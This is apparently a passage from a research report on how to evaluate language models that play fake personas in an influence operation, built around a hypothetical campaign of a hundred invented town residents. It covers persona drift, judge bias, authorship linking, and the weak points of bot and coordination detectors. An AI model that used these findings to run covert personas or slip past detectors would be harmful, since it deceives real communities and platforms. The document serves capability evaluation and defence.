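The last column is probably the most relevant to a three-month test, because an operator is unlikely to run Marta in one unbroken conversation. DeepPersona's 0.92 means about one basic fact in twelve changed the second time. With Consistent LLM, more than two thirds of the facts changed. Randomness in the model's choice of words is only part of the reason. With that randomness removed and the questions in a different order, DeepPersona rose slightly to 0.95, while Consistent LLM fell to 0.15.

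DeepPersona, Human Simulacra, Nemotron and Twin 2K 500 all ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, but their fresh-session scores range from 0.79 to 0.92. This suggests that the way a developer writes and supplies the persona description can matter a good deal, so an evaluator comparing two models should give both the same description in the same form.

The web searches add a check that the three formulas lack. If Marta names a hospital that never existed, she contradicts neither her description nor her past, but a neighbour who grew up in the town would notice. The combined score is hard to interpret because it also rises when a persona makes more checkable claims. Character.ai got the top score (0.71, against 0.66 for people) largely because it made so many of these claims, although more of them were false. For an influence operation, the share of false claims is the better figure to report.

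Cooperativeness also needs careful interpretation. Kim and colleagues told their participants to answer sincerely, but a real Marta might well refuse to answer a stranger's questions. An evaluator should report the two rates separately and have people judge whether a refusal is in character.

### A hundred rounds of conversation

An interview of 50 questions is much shorter than 273 messages. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) used dialogues of over 100 rounds to test seven models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the office manager Michael Scott, and also ran with no persona. Half of the dialogues were interviews about the character, and in the other half users asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan.

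The researchers cut each finished dialogue at ten evenly spaced points and asked their test questions at each point, because running a new long dialogue for every question would have cost too much. The questions never entered the main dialogue, so they could not remind the model of its role. Marta's evaluator could use the same method at the end of each week.

Knowledge of the character, style and staying in character all declined as the dialogues grew longer, and they declined faster when users asked for practical help. The models began to behave more as they do with no persona. Their scores on a personality test moved from the character's towards the baseline's, and by the last round the researchers found 41% fewer groups of words that distinguished a model's answers in character from its ordinary answers. Every dialogue fit within the model's context window (the amount of text it can take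 in at once), so the decline did not happen because the description was cut off. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the description's influence.

This is good evidence that persona drift has a direction. A baseline lets an evaluator see that Marta is turning into a helpful assistant, not only that she has changed. The models also refused more harmful requests as the dialogues went on, which again brought them closer to the baseline. In a test of influence operations, some of the apparent drift could therefore come from refusals. Running a helpful-only version of the model as well would show how much.

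Marta might drift more or less than these characters. Lestat was probably in the models' training data, whereas Marta is defined only by a page of description and her own posts. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest in the study drifted significantly, and none of the seven is close to the strongest models of late 2026.

Decline is not inevitable, either. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tested whether models kept to a rule through a series of distracting messages. Their average score was 90.9 at turn 3 and 90.0 at turn 12. One model was clearly unstable, and the others held steady. Twelve turns are too few to predict much about a hundred, let alone very long agent sessions, but the result is a reason to report each model's scores separately instead of averaging them.

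### Decisions as well as talk

Marta's likes and shares are part of her character too, and a model might write like her but choose what to like and share as an assistant would. *THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested choices directly by having models play investors who were overconfident, loss-averse or inclined to copy other investors. On each of 102 trading days, the model saw the result of its previous decision, along with the same stock price, news and company filings as in every other run, and chose to buy, hold or sell. The study used four models, two stocks, three personas and three ways of introducing the persona. Five runs of each combination produced 360 sequences of decisions, and runs with no persona produced another 40.

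Wang and colleagues require five conditions to hold together before they say that a persona governs decisions.

| Condition | What they found |
|---|---|
| The persona changes behaviour compared with no persona, by more than chance variation between runs | Met for actions in all 24 comparisons and for returns in 21 of 24 |
| Repeated runs of one persona resemble each other | Often not met: the overconfident GPT-5.4-mini's final return on Tesla varied by about 22 percentage points |
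| Different personas behave differently | Generally met |
| The difference does not come from repeating one action whatever happens | Not met in several cases: the overconfident Gemini 2.5 Flash bought Tesla on all 102 days in all five runs |
| The actions lean the way the persona implies | Met for overconfidence and herding, but not reliably for loss aversion |

For the third condition, the researchers divide the average distance between runs of different investor personas by the average distance between runs of the same persona. For actions, the distance between two runs is the share of days on which the actions differ. A ratio of 1 would mean that runs of different personas differ no more, on average, than runs of the same persona. The ratios for actions ranged from about 2 to 26.

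A persona can meet each of the first three conditions for a bad reason, so Wang and colleagues check all five together. The Gemini investor who bought every day differed from the baseline, matched itself perfectly across runs and was easy to tell from the others, but it was ignoring the market. GPT-5.4-mini reacted to each day's news but did not settle into a recognisable investor. Giving the models an example of the desired behaviour, or telling them to reason step by step, changed what they did but did not reliably fix either problem.

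The design carries over to Marta quite easily. At 20 posts a day for 13 weeks, she makes 1,820 choices to like, share, comment or ignore. An evaluator could replay the same feed five times to her and five times to the same model with no persona. If she ignores every post, her choices will be perfectly stable but useless as evidence. However, trading is very different from local politics, and a share price gives clearer feedback than a comment thread.

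Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, describe a check that needs no outside ratings of the persona. The persona fills in a personality questionnaire, makes 30 choices in short scenarios and answers 18 open questions. The researchers then correlate its self-description with its behaviour. The average correlation for 75 well-known characters and public figures was between 0.74 and 0.92, depending on how the model learned about them. But the self-descriptions correlated only 0.62 with an online community's ratings of the same people, so a persona can be consistent without closely matching the person it is meant to portray.

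### Judges that miss contradictions

Almost all these scores depend on model judges. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on pairs of a persona and a reply, only some of which matched. GPT-5.4 rated the right match highest in 97% of cases when the wrong persona was the exact opposite of the right one, but in only 44.6% when the mismatch was subtle. For Selene Mini, the judge that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used, the figure fell from 74.4% to 23.7%. Ties count as failures, which lowers the figures, but the judges did give high marks to many fluent replies that were out of character.

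This casts some doubt on the scores in *Persistent Personas?*, but less on its conclusion. One of its authors rated 250 items by hand and agreed with the judge fairly well (a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The count of distinguishing words, which didn't use a judge, supported the same conclusion.

Other work suggests that a judge model's error depends on the task. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's ratings of role-play answers correlated 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two people, whose ratings correlated 0.88 with each other. Kim and colleagues also found that their judge agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another. But *CPO* (2025) reports that its best judge chose the better of two role-play dialogues only 73.9% of the time, even where five people all agreed. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to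 identify which character was speaking, using only cases that were difficult for another model. The best model got 68.8% right, and people got 90.8%. So an evaluator can probably trust a good judge more to give broad ratings and check plain facts than to catch small slips in character.

High agreement between a judge and human readers can also be misleading. If 95% of Marta's replies are consistent, a judge that calls every reply consistent will agree with a careful reader 95% of the time but miss every inconsistency. Abdulhai and colleagues report 94% agreement on line-to-line consistency in casual conversation, where nearly all the replies were consistent. On question-and-answer consistency in the same conversations, agreement was just under 50%.

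An evaluator can find out what a judge misses by planting contradictions in copies of the conversations. *RankJudge* (2026) describes how to make them subtle by changing a qualifier in a later reply, so that "the primary factor" becomes "one of several factors", and wording that reply differently from the earlier one. *TWIST* (2026), a proposed test of conversational memory, requires a judge to reject at least 95% of planted wrong answers and publishes the rejection rate beside the scores. It also breaks the rate down by error type, because a judge that is lenient on one type can inflate the score that matters.

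Judges can err in the other direction as well. *CompliBench* (2026) found that they penalised acceptable turns in a dialogue too often while missing real violations. The evaluator therefore needs two error rates: the share of real contradictions that the judge catches, *s*, and the share of consistent replies that it wrongly flags, *b*. If the judge flags a share *f* of all replies, the true share of contradictions is approximately

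$$p = \frac{f - b}{s - b}$$

Suppose a judge catches 60% of planted contradictions and wrongly flags 3% of consistent replies. If it flags 5.3% of Marta's messages, about 4% of her messages actually contain contradictions. The two totals are close because the judge's errors partly cancel, but more than half of the flagged messages are consistent, and the judge has missed four in ten contradictions. People should therefore read a sample of the messages the judge passed as well as the ones it flagged. The formula also assumes that planted contradictions are about as hard to spot as natural ones, which only human readers can check.

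Two changes to the judge seem to help. In *VISTA* (2025), giving judges the full dialogue when they checked each claim raised their scores for detecting contradictions by 9 to 61 points, depending on the model, mostly because they missed fewer. Li and colleagues had the judge score each reply separately on what it tries to do, how it treats the other person and how it is worded. A small Qwen model's score on the subtle mismatches rose from 36.5% to 68.2%, well above that of GPT-5.4 using a single overall rating. This method requires access to the judge's internal probabilities, so it works best with open models.

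### Judges that share the model's habits

A judge may also give high scores to the wrong things. If the tested model opens each of Marta's comments with a polite concession, a judge trained on similar text may rate this as natural, while her neighbours would suspect that a professional was writing the comments for her.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) has the clearest evidence of the danger, though it concerns models' ordinary behaviour rather than personas. Contreras asked 25 models to describe their own habits, then had 151 people and three model judges rate samples of the models' writing. On responsiveness (how far a model adapts to and engages with the user), the self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The difference rests on a single test that was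 only just significant, so it is suggestive at best. If it is real, the usual safeguard of using several model judges would not reveal the problem, because they could all share the same bias.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found self-preference when judges used detailed criteria, and on two of its tests the bias grew with the length of the answer. A judge from another developer is a sensible precaution, but Contreras already used one for every model.

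A ranking that changes with the judge is a warning sign, because if model A beats model B under one judge and loses under another, at least one of the judges is wrong. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which reviews attempts to separate bias from real differences in quality, notes that a judge may still have a good reason to favour models from its own family. Human ratings of the same replies can settle whether the preference is justified. The raters should not know which model wrote each reply, and several should read each one, because people disagree too. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, two human raters gave the same verdict only about 73% of the time.

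### Personas too bland or too perfect

A persona can avoid contradictions by saying little. Twin 2K 500 contradicted itself in 2% of replies, less often than the human participants, but it answered only 38% of the questions. Marta could get excellent consistency scores on a town forum by always agreeing that both sides have good points, but she would hardly seem like a person.

A bland persona scores high on consistency but barely beats the baseline, and it makes few specific claims. An evaluator can count the new checkable facts in every hundred messages and report that number next to the consistency score. The evaluator can also give readers a week of Marta's posts without her name or biography and ask them to pick her description from a list that includes some similar people. If they cannot, the posts reveal too little about her to test whether she stays consistent.

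A persona can also be too consistent to be believable. Real people forget what year they moved house and tell the same story in different ways. In the interviews by Kim and colleagues, about 6% of people's replies contradicted something said earlier, compared with 2% or 3% for four of the persona groups. People also lost marks for not repeating their earlier answers, since some replied to the second round of questions with "I already answered that".

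On these figures, a single persona scoring 0.98 isn't suspicious, because people varied enough that many of them would have scored 0.98 too, but a hundred personas all scoring 0.98 would be much stranger. A score of 1.00 is therefore the wrong target for Marta. The evaluator should have a group of real people write under the same conditions, for as many weeks as the budget allows, and compare both the average and the spread of their scores with the personas'. Readers can then examine the individual errors. A woman who gives two different years for her retirement has probably misremembered, but one who gives two different numbers of children has made a more serious error, which an average score would hide.

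## Testing whether many personas can be told apart

All hundred personas in the core test could stay in character for 13 weeks and still share a few habits that the town's real residents lack. A reader or a platform might then link the accounts without catching any of them in a contradiction. To test for this, an evaluator has to compare the personas with one another and with real people, whom many studies leave out.

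### Why personas from one model converge

Each persona is usually a page of description given to the same model. Marta's page probably doesn't cover how she opens a comment or what she compares the council to when she is annoyed. The model fills these gaps with its most likely wording, and will tend to do the same for the apprentice.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, showed how little a model's usual wording can vary. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had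 an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 and sometimes shared whole phrases.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures overstate the problem, because answers to the same request are bound to be somewhat alike, whoever writes them. Even answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Fifteen newer models also averaged 0.805, much as in the original study.

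Neither team compared the models with people. About 80% of the newer models' metaphors for time used a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers but dropped them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. An evaluator who needs real residents' writing could easily have the same problem.

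In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) compared real Telegram channels with 100 simulated ones, each based on a real channel's posting history and all run on one open model. They scored how often each channel published nearly the same thing as other channels within six hours, adjusting for how much it posted. Over the same week, the median score was 0.14 for the real channels and 6.1 for the simulated ones, about 40 times higher. Part of this gap comes from the choice of subject, because the simulated channels wrote about the Gaza and Iran conflicts twice as often as the real ones. The comparison is still the clearest evidence that many characters run by one model end up more alike than the originals.

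Adding personas does not seem to increase variety much. When Xiao and colleagues expanded their simulated population from 50 to 1,100 people, it covered little more of the range of real personalities. Further training on role-play narrowed the range of answers in both models they could compare before and after. They suspect that training a model to be a helpful assistant contributes to the sameness, but they tested no models without such training.

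### Variation between personas and within them

Distinctness is variation between personas relative to variation within each one. If Marta's sentences average nine words and the apprentice's average eleven, the difference means little when both of them vary from four words to thirty. One common measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that comes from differences between personas:

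$$D = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Xiao and colleagues calculated the share of variation that was between personas for seven features of language, using three self-introductions from each persona. The results ranged from 0.17 for MiniMax's role-play model to 0.51 for Qwen3-4B. The other 83% of the MiniMax model's variation was between introductions by the same persona. Qwen3-4B scored higher partly because its introductions followed rigid templates.

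In *Stable Personas*, by contrast, the assigned persona explained about 90% of the variation in scores. But those personas had a low, moderate or high level of one trait, and the scores measured that same trait. Marta's evaluator has to tell apart people who are much more alike, using features that nobody wrote into their descriptions.

The ratio can also hide what is going on. The table gives invented variances for sentence length in three groups of writers.

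| Group | Variance between writers | Variance within a writer | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 16 | 48 | 0.25 |
| Personas with rigid habits | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Personas with a narrow range | 4 | 12 | 0.25 |

The rigid personas score best, although no resident writes so uniformly. The narrow personas match the residents' score exactly but have a quarter of their variety. An evaluator should therefore report the two variances separately, alongside the variances of real people writing on the same subjects.

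A low ratio matters less when an observer has many posts to average. If posts vary independently, the reliability of a persona's average over *n* posts is

$$R_n = \frac{nD}{1 + (n-1)D}$$

With *D* at 0.17, this gives 0.80 for 20 posts and 0.98 for the 273 that each persona writes in the core test. Personas that are hard to tell apart in a short test may be easy to distinguish after three months. Averaging also makes a habit that all the personas share easier to notice.

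### Authorship and style

Authorship attribution identifies which of several known writers produced a text, while authorship verification determines whether two texts have the same writer. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) lists the classical evidence as the frequency of function words (such as "the" and "of"), patterns of syntax, and short strings of characters. These depend less on a text's topic than ordinary vocabulary does.

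In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) used verification to test how distinct personas are. Nine text model configurations and one voice model played eight kinds of customer, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, in conversations with five customer-service agents. The researchers represented each customer's side of a conversation by its short character strings and measured the similarity of every pair of conversations. Their score, the AUC (area under the curve), is here the chance that two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

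When the personas had ordinary descriptions of their traits, text scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.57. Descriptions that specified measurable features of style raised most models' scores but barely affected those of the Gemini models. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 0.67. More capable models did not consistently do better, as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reached 0.65.

Several scores are below 0.5, which is odd because personas with no distinct style should score about 0.5, the same as guessing. The subject matter is probably the cause. Each persona did each of the five scenarios once, so two conversations by the same persona never shared a scenario, while some pairs by different personas did. Marta's evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing only posts on different subjects.

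The scores are also hard to judge because the study didn't test how well the method separates real customers. Across the five agents, the AUC rose with the average length of the conversations (a correlation of 0.79). The hardest personas to tell apart were those whose style consisted mainly of leaving things out, such as the busy multitasker. Marta may be hard to tell apart for the same reason, since her style is mostly short sentences and a lack of pleasantries. Some personas that followed their style closely sounded unnatural, repeating "Thank you so much!" instead of varying their politeness.

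Another method measures the distance between style embeddings, which represent how a text is written and are meant to ignore its subject. The evaluator takes the average distance between posts from different personas and divides it by the average distance between posts from the same persona. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) used distances to test whether six recent models could write like particular people. Most did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, and authors whose samples were consistent were the easiest to imitate. The models also kept their own tendencies to use certain words and phrases, and a trained classifier could use such differences to separate human texts from those of the six models.

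Clearly different personas can still share a writing habit. In *LLMpedia* (2026), models wrote encyclopedia articles under several personas, including a left-leaning and a conservative one. Articles by different personas named different people and shared few three-word phrases, but the similarity of their function words was 0.96 to 0.98. This figure would be easier to interpret alongside a comparable one for different human authors, because all English prose relies on the same small set of function words, and encyclopedia articles leave little room for a personal voice.

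The evaluator therefore needs to test whether an observer can tell Marta from the apprentice, and whether the observer would guess that one writer was behind both. To test the second, the evaluator can mix the personas' posts with posts by real residents and run an authorship verification method on every pair of accounts. If the method links 1% of persona pairs and 1% of resident pairs, the personas are no more alike than the residents. If it links 5% of persona pairs and still 1% of resident pairs, the personas share something that the residents don't.

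### Opinions and timing

An operation wants most of its personas to agree about the bypass, so agreement on that question shows little. Real opponents of a road still disagree about parking, dogs, council tax and much else. An evaluator can ask every persona about such side issues and calculate the effective number of answers, where *p*_c is the share of personas choosing answer *c*:

$$E = \frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}$$

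On a five-point scale, *E* is 5 if the personas choose all five answers equally often and 1 if they all choose the same one. If 80 of the hundred personas choose the middle option and ten choose each of its neighbours, *E* is about 1.5.

On the personality inventory used by Xiao and colleagues, the range of answers averaged 3.69 for real people and between 1.36 and 3.58 for seven of the eight models. The lowest model, CoSER-Llama-8B, chose the middle option 83.7% of the time. But it had the widest range of any model (4.27) when the personas rated 131 moral dilemmas. Qwen3-4B averaged only 1.20 on the dilemmas, and on 17 of them it gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas. The evaluator should therefore ask several kinds of questions.

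Personas also need to disagree where the real groups they represent disagree. Across the models, a persona's assigned politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in its moral judgements. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* compared models with real survey groups and found weak or negative correlations between how much the groups disagreed and how much the matching personas did. A simulated town could have plenty of disagreement but give allotment holders the views of lorry drivers, and vice versa.

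The evaluator can compare timing by counting how often two accounts post in the same two-minute slot. A day has 720 such slots, so two accounts that each post three times a day at random should share about 3 × 3 / 720 = 0.0125 slots a day, or 1.1 over 13 weeks. If they post only during sixteen waking hours, the figure rises to 1.7. Random posting is therefore unlikely to explain a pair that shares twenty slots.

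Synchronised posting may be innocent, because real people react to the same events. In the Telegram data collected by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, about one in ten forwarded messages appeared within roughly two minutes of the original. The personas' posts should therefore be no more synchronised than those of residents who follow the same local news. In many tests, the scaffold decides when each account posts, so the result may be weak evidence about the model.

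### The arithmetic of pairs

Small resemblances become a bigger problem as the number of personas grows. If *n* personas run at once and an observer has a chance *q* of linking any given pair, independently of the other pairs, then a given persona escapes every link with probability

$$P = (1-q)^{n-1}$$

The table uses a 1% chance per pair. Its size of seven comes from the Iranian operation, which invented at least seven journalists. The other sizes come from the bypass example and the two versions of the test.

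| Personas | Pairs | Expected linked pairs | Chance that a given persona escapes every link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 0.2 | 94% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 12 | 61% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 50 | 37% |
| 300 | 44,850 | 449 | 5% |

A level of resemblance that hardly matters for seven journalists would therefore expose most of a hundred neighbours. For each of the hundred to have a 95% chance of not being linked to any other, *q* would have to be about 0.05%, or one pair in 1,900. At that rate, a full test with 100 personas would produce only two or three links, too few to measure *q* precisely in a single run.

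The assumption of independence is unrealistic, and dropping it greatly changes how many personas escape. Suppose ten of the hundred personas share a catchphrase, and an observer links all 45 pairs among them and no others. Those links make up 0.9% of all pairs, close to the rate in the table, but 90 personas escape instead of 37. Or suppose all hundred share one obscure habit, and somebody has a 1% chance of noticing it. The chance of linking each pair is still 1%, but all the personas escape 99% of the time and all are linked the other 1%.

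Real links probably have both patterns. If Marta resembles the apprentice and the apprentice resembles a third persona, Marta is likely to resemble the third persona too. Bland personas may match dozens of others, while vivid ones may match none. A platform that finds one suspicious pair may also examine the accounts around it, which makes it more likely to find another.

An evaluator should therefore publish the pattern of links along with the average rate. Two easily understood measures of that pattern are the number of personas with no links and the size of the largest linked group. The test also needs several different sets of personas, because 4,950 pairs drawn from the same hundred personas are much weaker evidence than 4,950 unrelated pairs.

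Combining detectors raises a similar problem. If two detectors each miss 30% of a model's posts and their errors are independent, only 9% of the posts would get past both. But *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that text that was easy for one detector tended to be easy for the other. The correlation between their verdicts on AI text ranged from 0.18 to 0.56. At 0.56, about 21% of the posts would get past both detectors.

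### Consistency as a possible clue

An unnaturally steady persona may also be easier to detect. Olejnik (2025) raises this possibility in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, a study of four small models that can run on consumer hardware. Each model played eight political personas, defined by ideology, style, tone and a general stance such as agreeing or disagreeing. The personas replied to 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They answered the original post in half of the runs, and the comment that the post's writer had found most convincing in the other half. The models produced 11,520 replies and never refused.

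One of the four models, a version of Qwen3, judged all the replies. It gave separate marks from 1 to 5 for style, tone and political stance, and the persona's fidelity score was the average of the three. The models all scored between about 3.9 and 4.4, and the choice of persona mattered more than the choice of model. Replies to an opposing argument kept more closely to the assigned ideology, and the share of strongly extreme replies from the far-left and far-right personas rose from 42–64% to 69–85%, depending on the model.

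Using one of the tested models, Qwen, as the judge is a weakness, though it did not obviously favour its own replies, which got the lowest fidelity scores in most of the comparisons. The lack of human raters is a more serious gap. A score of 4 shows that one small model judged another to have followed a short list of traits, which is weaker evidence than a Reddit user believing the persona.

Olejnik found that the personas' expression changed little across topics and between the two kinds of reply, and suggested that such "excessive consistency" could help defenders find them. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the study did not test it, as it had no detector and no real users to compare with. Each reply was a separate short text, so the results cannot show how steady a persona would be over months. The interviews by Kim and colleagues give the hypothesis some support, since real people contradicted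 themselves more often than several groups of personas did.

If the hypothesis is right, making Marta more rigid involves a tradeoff. It lowers the variation within her posts, which raises *D* and makes her easier to tell from the apprentice, but it could also make her easier to tell from a human being. Loosening her style could make her harder to tell from the other personas, because a model that departs from her description may fall back on the wording it uses for everyone.

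The two goals are compatible in principle, since real people manage both. A retired nurse can be curt with the council and gentle with a neighbour, and still be recognisably herself with both. So the residents' range should be the target for both distinctness and consistency.

### How well detectors work

Detectors of AI-written text are much better at judging accounts than single messages. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two open models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, then trained detectors on the imitations. On single messages, their best detector had an AUC of 0.97 on new data similar to its training data, but the best AUC on messages from real Twitter bots was only 0.72. When they averaged the scores across each account's messages, the best AUC for the real bots rose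 to 0.99. Twenty messages per account were enough for an AUC of about 0.97, and Marta will write that many within a week.

The detectors would probably do worse now. Trokhymovych and colleagues note that the real bots came from 2023 and had revealed themselves by accident, which made them relatively easy to spot. In the imitation data, text from the larger model was harder to detect.

An AUC also doesn't measure how many real people a detector would wrongly flag. Suppose a regional platform has 20,000 real accounts and Marta's operation adds fifty fake ones. A detector that catches 90% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones would flag 45 personas and 200 real people, so fewer than one in five flagged accounts would be fake.

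False-positive rates can be far above 1%. In *CrisisFake* (2026), a detector made for social media flagged 39.0% of AI-written posts about disasters and 37.8% of human posts, so it barely distinguished the two. A Llama model used as a judge flagged more of the human posts (19.2%) than the AI ones (13.3%). *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) cites a test of 13 detectors whose false-positive rates on human writing ranged from 0% to 100%. It also shows that a threshold chosen to flag 1% of longer human passages can flag a very different share of short ones. It proposes that detectors give no verdict when they have too little text. Detectors are also known to wrongly flag writing by non-native speakers, which matters in any town with immigrants.

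Other detectors look for coordination, regardless of who or what wrote the text. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested five of them by planting invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels among up to 195 real Telegram channels, so they knew exactly which channels a detector should find.

The simpler detectors worked only on the behaviour they were designed for. The timing detector had an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97 when the channels posted within five minutes of one another, but was close to guessing when they didn't. A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It separated every campaign that pushed its message four times a day per channel from the real channels. At a threshold that caught 80% of such a campaign's channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the real ones.

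A quieter campaign, with one message a day in ten different voices, was much harder to find. The AUC was still 0.87, but the ten most suspicious channels included on average only 0.3 from the campaign. Catching eight of the campaign's ten channels would have meant wrongly flagging 16.6% of the real channels, or about thirty. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of the real channels in one political group, 2% in another and none in a third, mostly because some real channels repeat the same sources. Some of the groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

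Evidence from live platforms mostly concerns cruder accounts. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated accounts posting on Japanese-language X, and X had suspended 96.79% of them by the time the researchers checked. These accounts used simple automation and got most of their reactions from one another. The suspension rate can't be used to estimate how many well-made personas X misses, because the researchers could count only the accounts they had found.

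The choice of real accounts for comparison can also make a detector look better than it is. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that random samples of users make detection look too easy, and recommends comparing bots with harmless people who post just as often. For Marta, those people are the retired residents who comment on everything. An evaluator should report how many personas a detector catches when it wrongly flags, say, 1% of such people, and do this separately for each community in the town.

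Another reason to use real comparison accounts is that simulated ones can make personas harder to detect. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis moved a campaign from the real Telegram data into their simulation, the AUC of the detector based on meaning fell from 1.00 to about 0.6. This was partly because the campaign's channels published more ordinary posts in the simulation, which diluted the signal, but mainly because the simulated channels around them were already so alike. Fifty personas in a town of model-written neighbours would be hard to detect for the same reason, even if real residents would have noticed them quickly.

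## Testing whether a persona can keep up relationships with people

Each persona in the core test has five continuing contacts, so a hundred personas have 500 relationships. An evaluator can measure recall, fitting use and trust in each one. Recall is whether Marta knows in week six what her neighbour told her in week two. Fitting use is whether she brings it up when a friend would, and not otherwise. Trust is whether the neighbour believes in Marta, confides in her and acts on her suggestions. Model judges can score recall and much of fitting use. Trust has to be tested on real people, who can get hurt, so there is much less evidence about it.

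### How a memory test works

A multi-session memory test consists of a long series of separate conversations, questions about them, and an answer key. Real chats are private, so researchers usually have models write the conversations. *Hippocampus* (2026) describes how this was done for LoCoMo, a widely used test from 2024. Two models with invented biographies and timelines of events talked over many sessions, and people then fixed the inconsistencies. *AMA* (2026) reports that LoCoMo has ten conversations with an average of 27.2 sessions each. Of the 1,540 questions that researchers usually score, 841 need one retrieved fact, 282 need several facts combined, 321 concern time, and 96 need outside knowledge.

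*LongMemEval* (2024) tests how well a chat assistant remembers its user. It covers five abilities: extracting facts, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about time, noticing when facts change, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. The usual version has 500 questions, each with its own history of roughly 40 to 60 sessions. A model grades each answer by comparing it with the answer key.

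Both tests are now close to saturated. Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, ran one system twice on LongMemEval and got 479 and 475 questions right out of 500. When the judge regraded the first run's answers, three verdicts changed and the score fell to 478, so a lead of one or two questions is not evidence that one system is better. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Remember*, tested a memory system called SimpleMem on LoCoMo, and it scored 93.7%. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) cites an estimate that about 6.4% of LoCoMo's labels are wrong, which would leave almost no room for improvement.

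LoCoMo also has 446 refusal questions, which test whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. But *ATANT v1.1* (2026) found that 444 of them have an empty reference answer, and recent comparisons usually leave them out. This gap matters for Marta because she should be puzzled if the neighbour says "as I told you" about something the neighbour never mentioned. A model that plays along may invent a shared past that the neighbour knows is false.

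Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) found in *From Recall to Forgetting* that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's need evidence from at most two earlier sessions. Their test, Memora, covers up to three months and focuses on facts that change.

### A fact that changes between sessions

Memora starts with ten invented users who have preferences, activities and goals. A simulator decides which facts each user adds, changes or withdraws in each session, and records what is true before and after. Models then write the conversations from this record, which also serves as the answer key. Three other models check that each conversation contains the intended change and no extra facts, and people check a 5% sample. In the three-month version, each user has an average of 1,991 sessions, far more contact than a neighbour would have with Marta.

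Each question has two kinds of criteria. Presence criteria list the current facts that an answer should include, and forgetting criteria list the outdated facts that it should leave out. If *M* is the share of presence criteria that the answer meets and *F* is the share of forgetting criteria, the score is

$$\text{FAMA} = \max\bigl(0,\; M - \lambda(1 - F)\bigr), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}} + N_{\text{forget}}}$$

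where each *N* is a number of criteria. FAMA stands for forgetting-aware memory accuracy.

Suppose the neighbour tells Marta in week two that her husband will have a knee operation in week five. In week four she says the hospital has moved it to week eight, and in week six she mentions they had a quiet weekend. The evaluator sets two presence criteria (the knee operation and its new date) and one forgetting criterion (Marta must not treat the operation as over), so λ is 1/3.

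| Marta's reply in week six | Current facts included | Outdated fact avoided | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopes his knee will hold out until the operation in week eight | 2 of 2 | Yes | 1.00 |
| Asks if he is home from his knee operation, then wishes him luck for week eight | 2 of 2 | No | 0.67 |
| Asks how the knee operation went | 1 of 2 | No | 0.17 |
| Says that a quiet weekend sounds lovely | 0 of 2 | Yes | 0.00 |

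The formula works well for an assistant answering a question, but it ranks the last two replies in the wrong order for a persona. The remark about the weekend is harmless, while asking how the operation went shows that Marta forgot what the neighbour told her in week four. The second reply contradicts itself and still gets two thirds of the marks. An evaluator testing personas should therefore report *M* and *F* separately and count every use of an outdated fact as an error.

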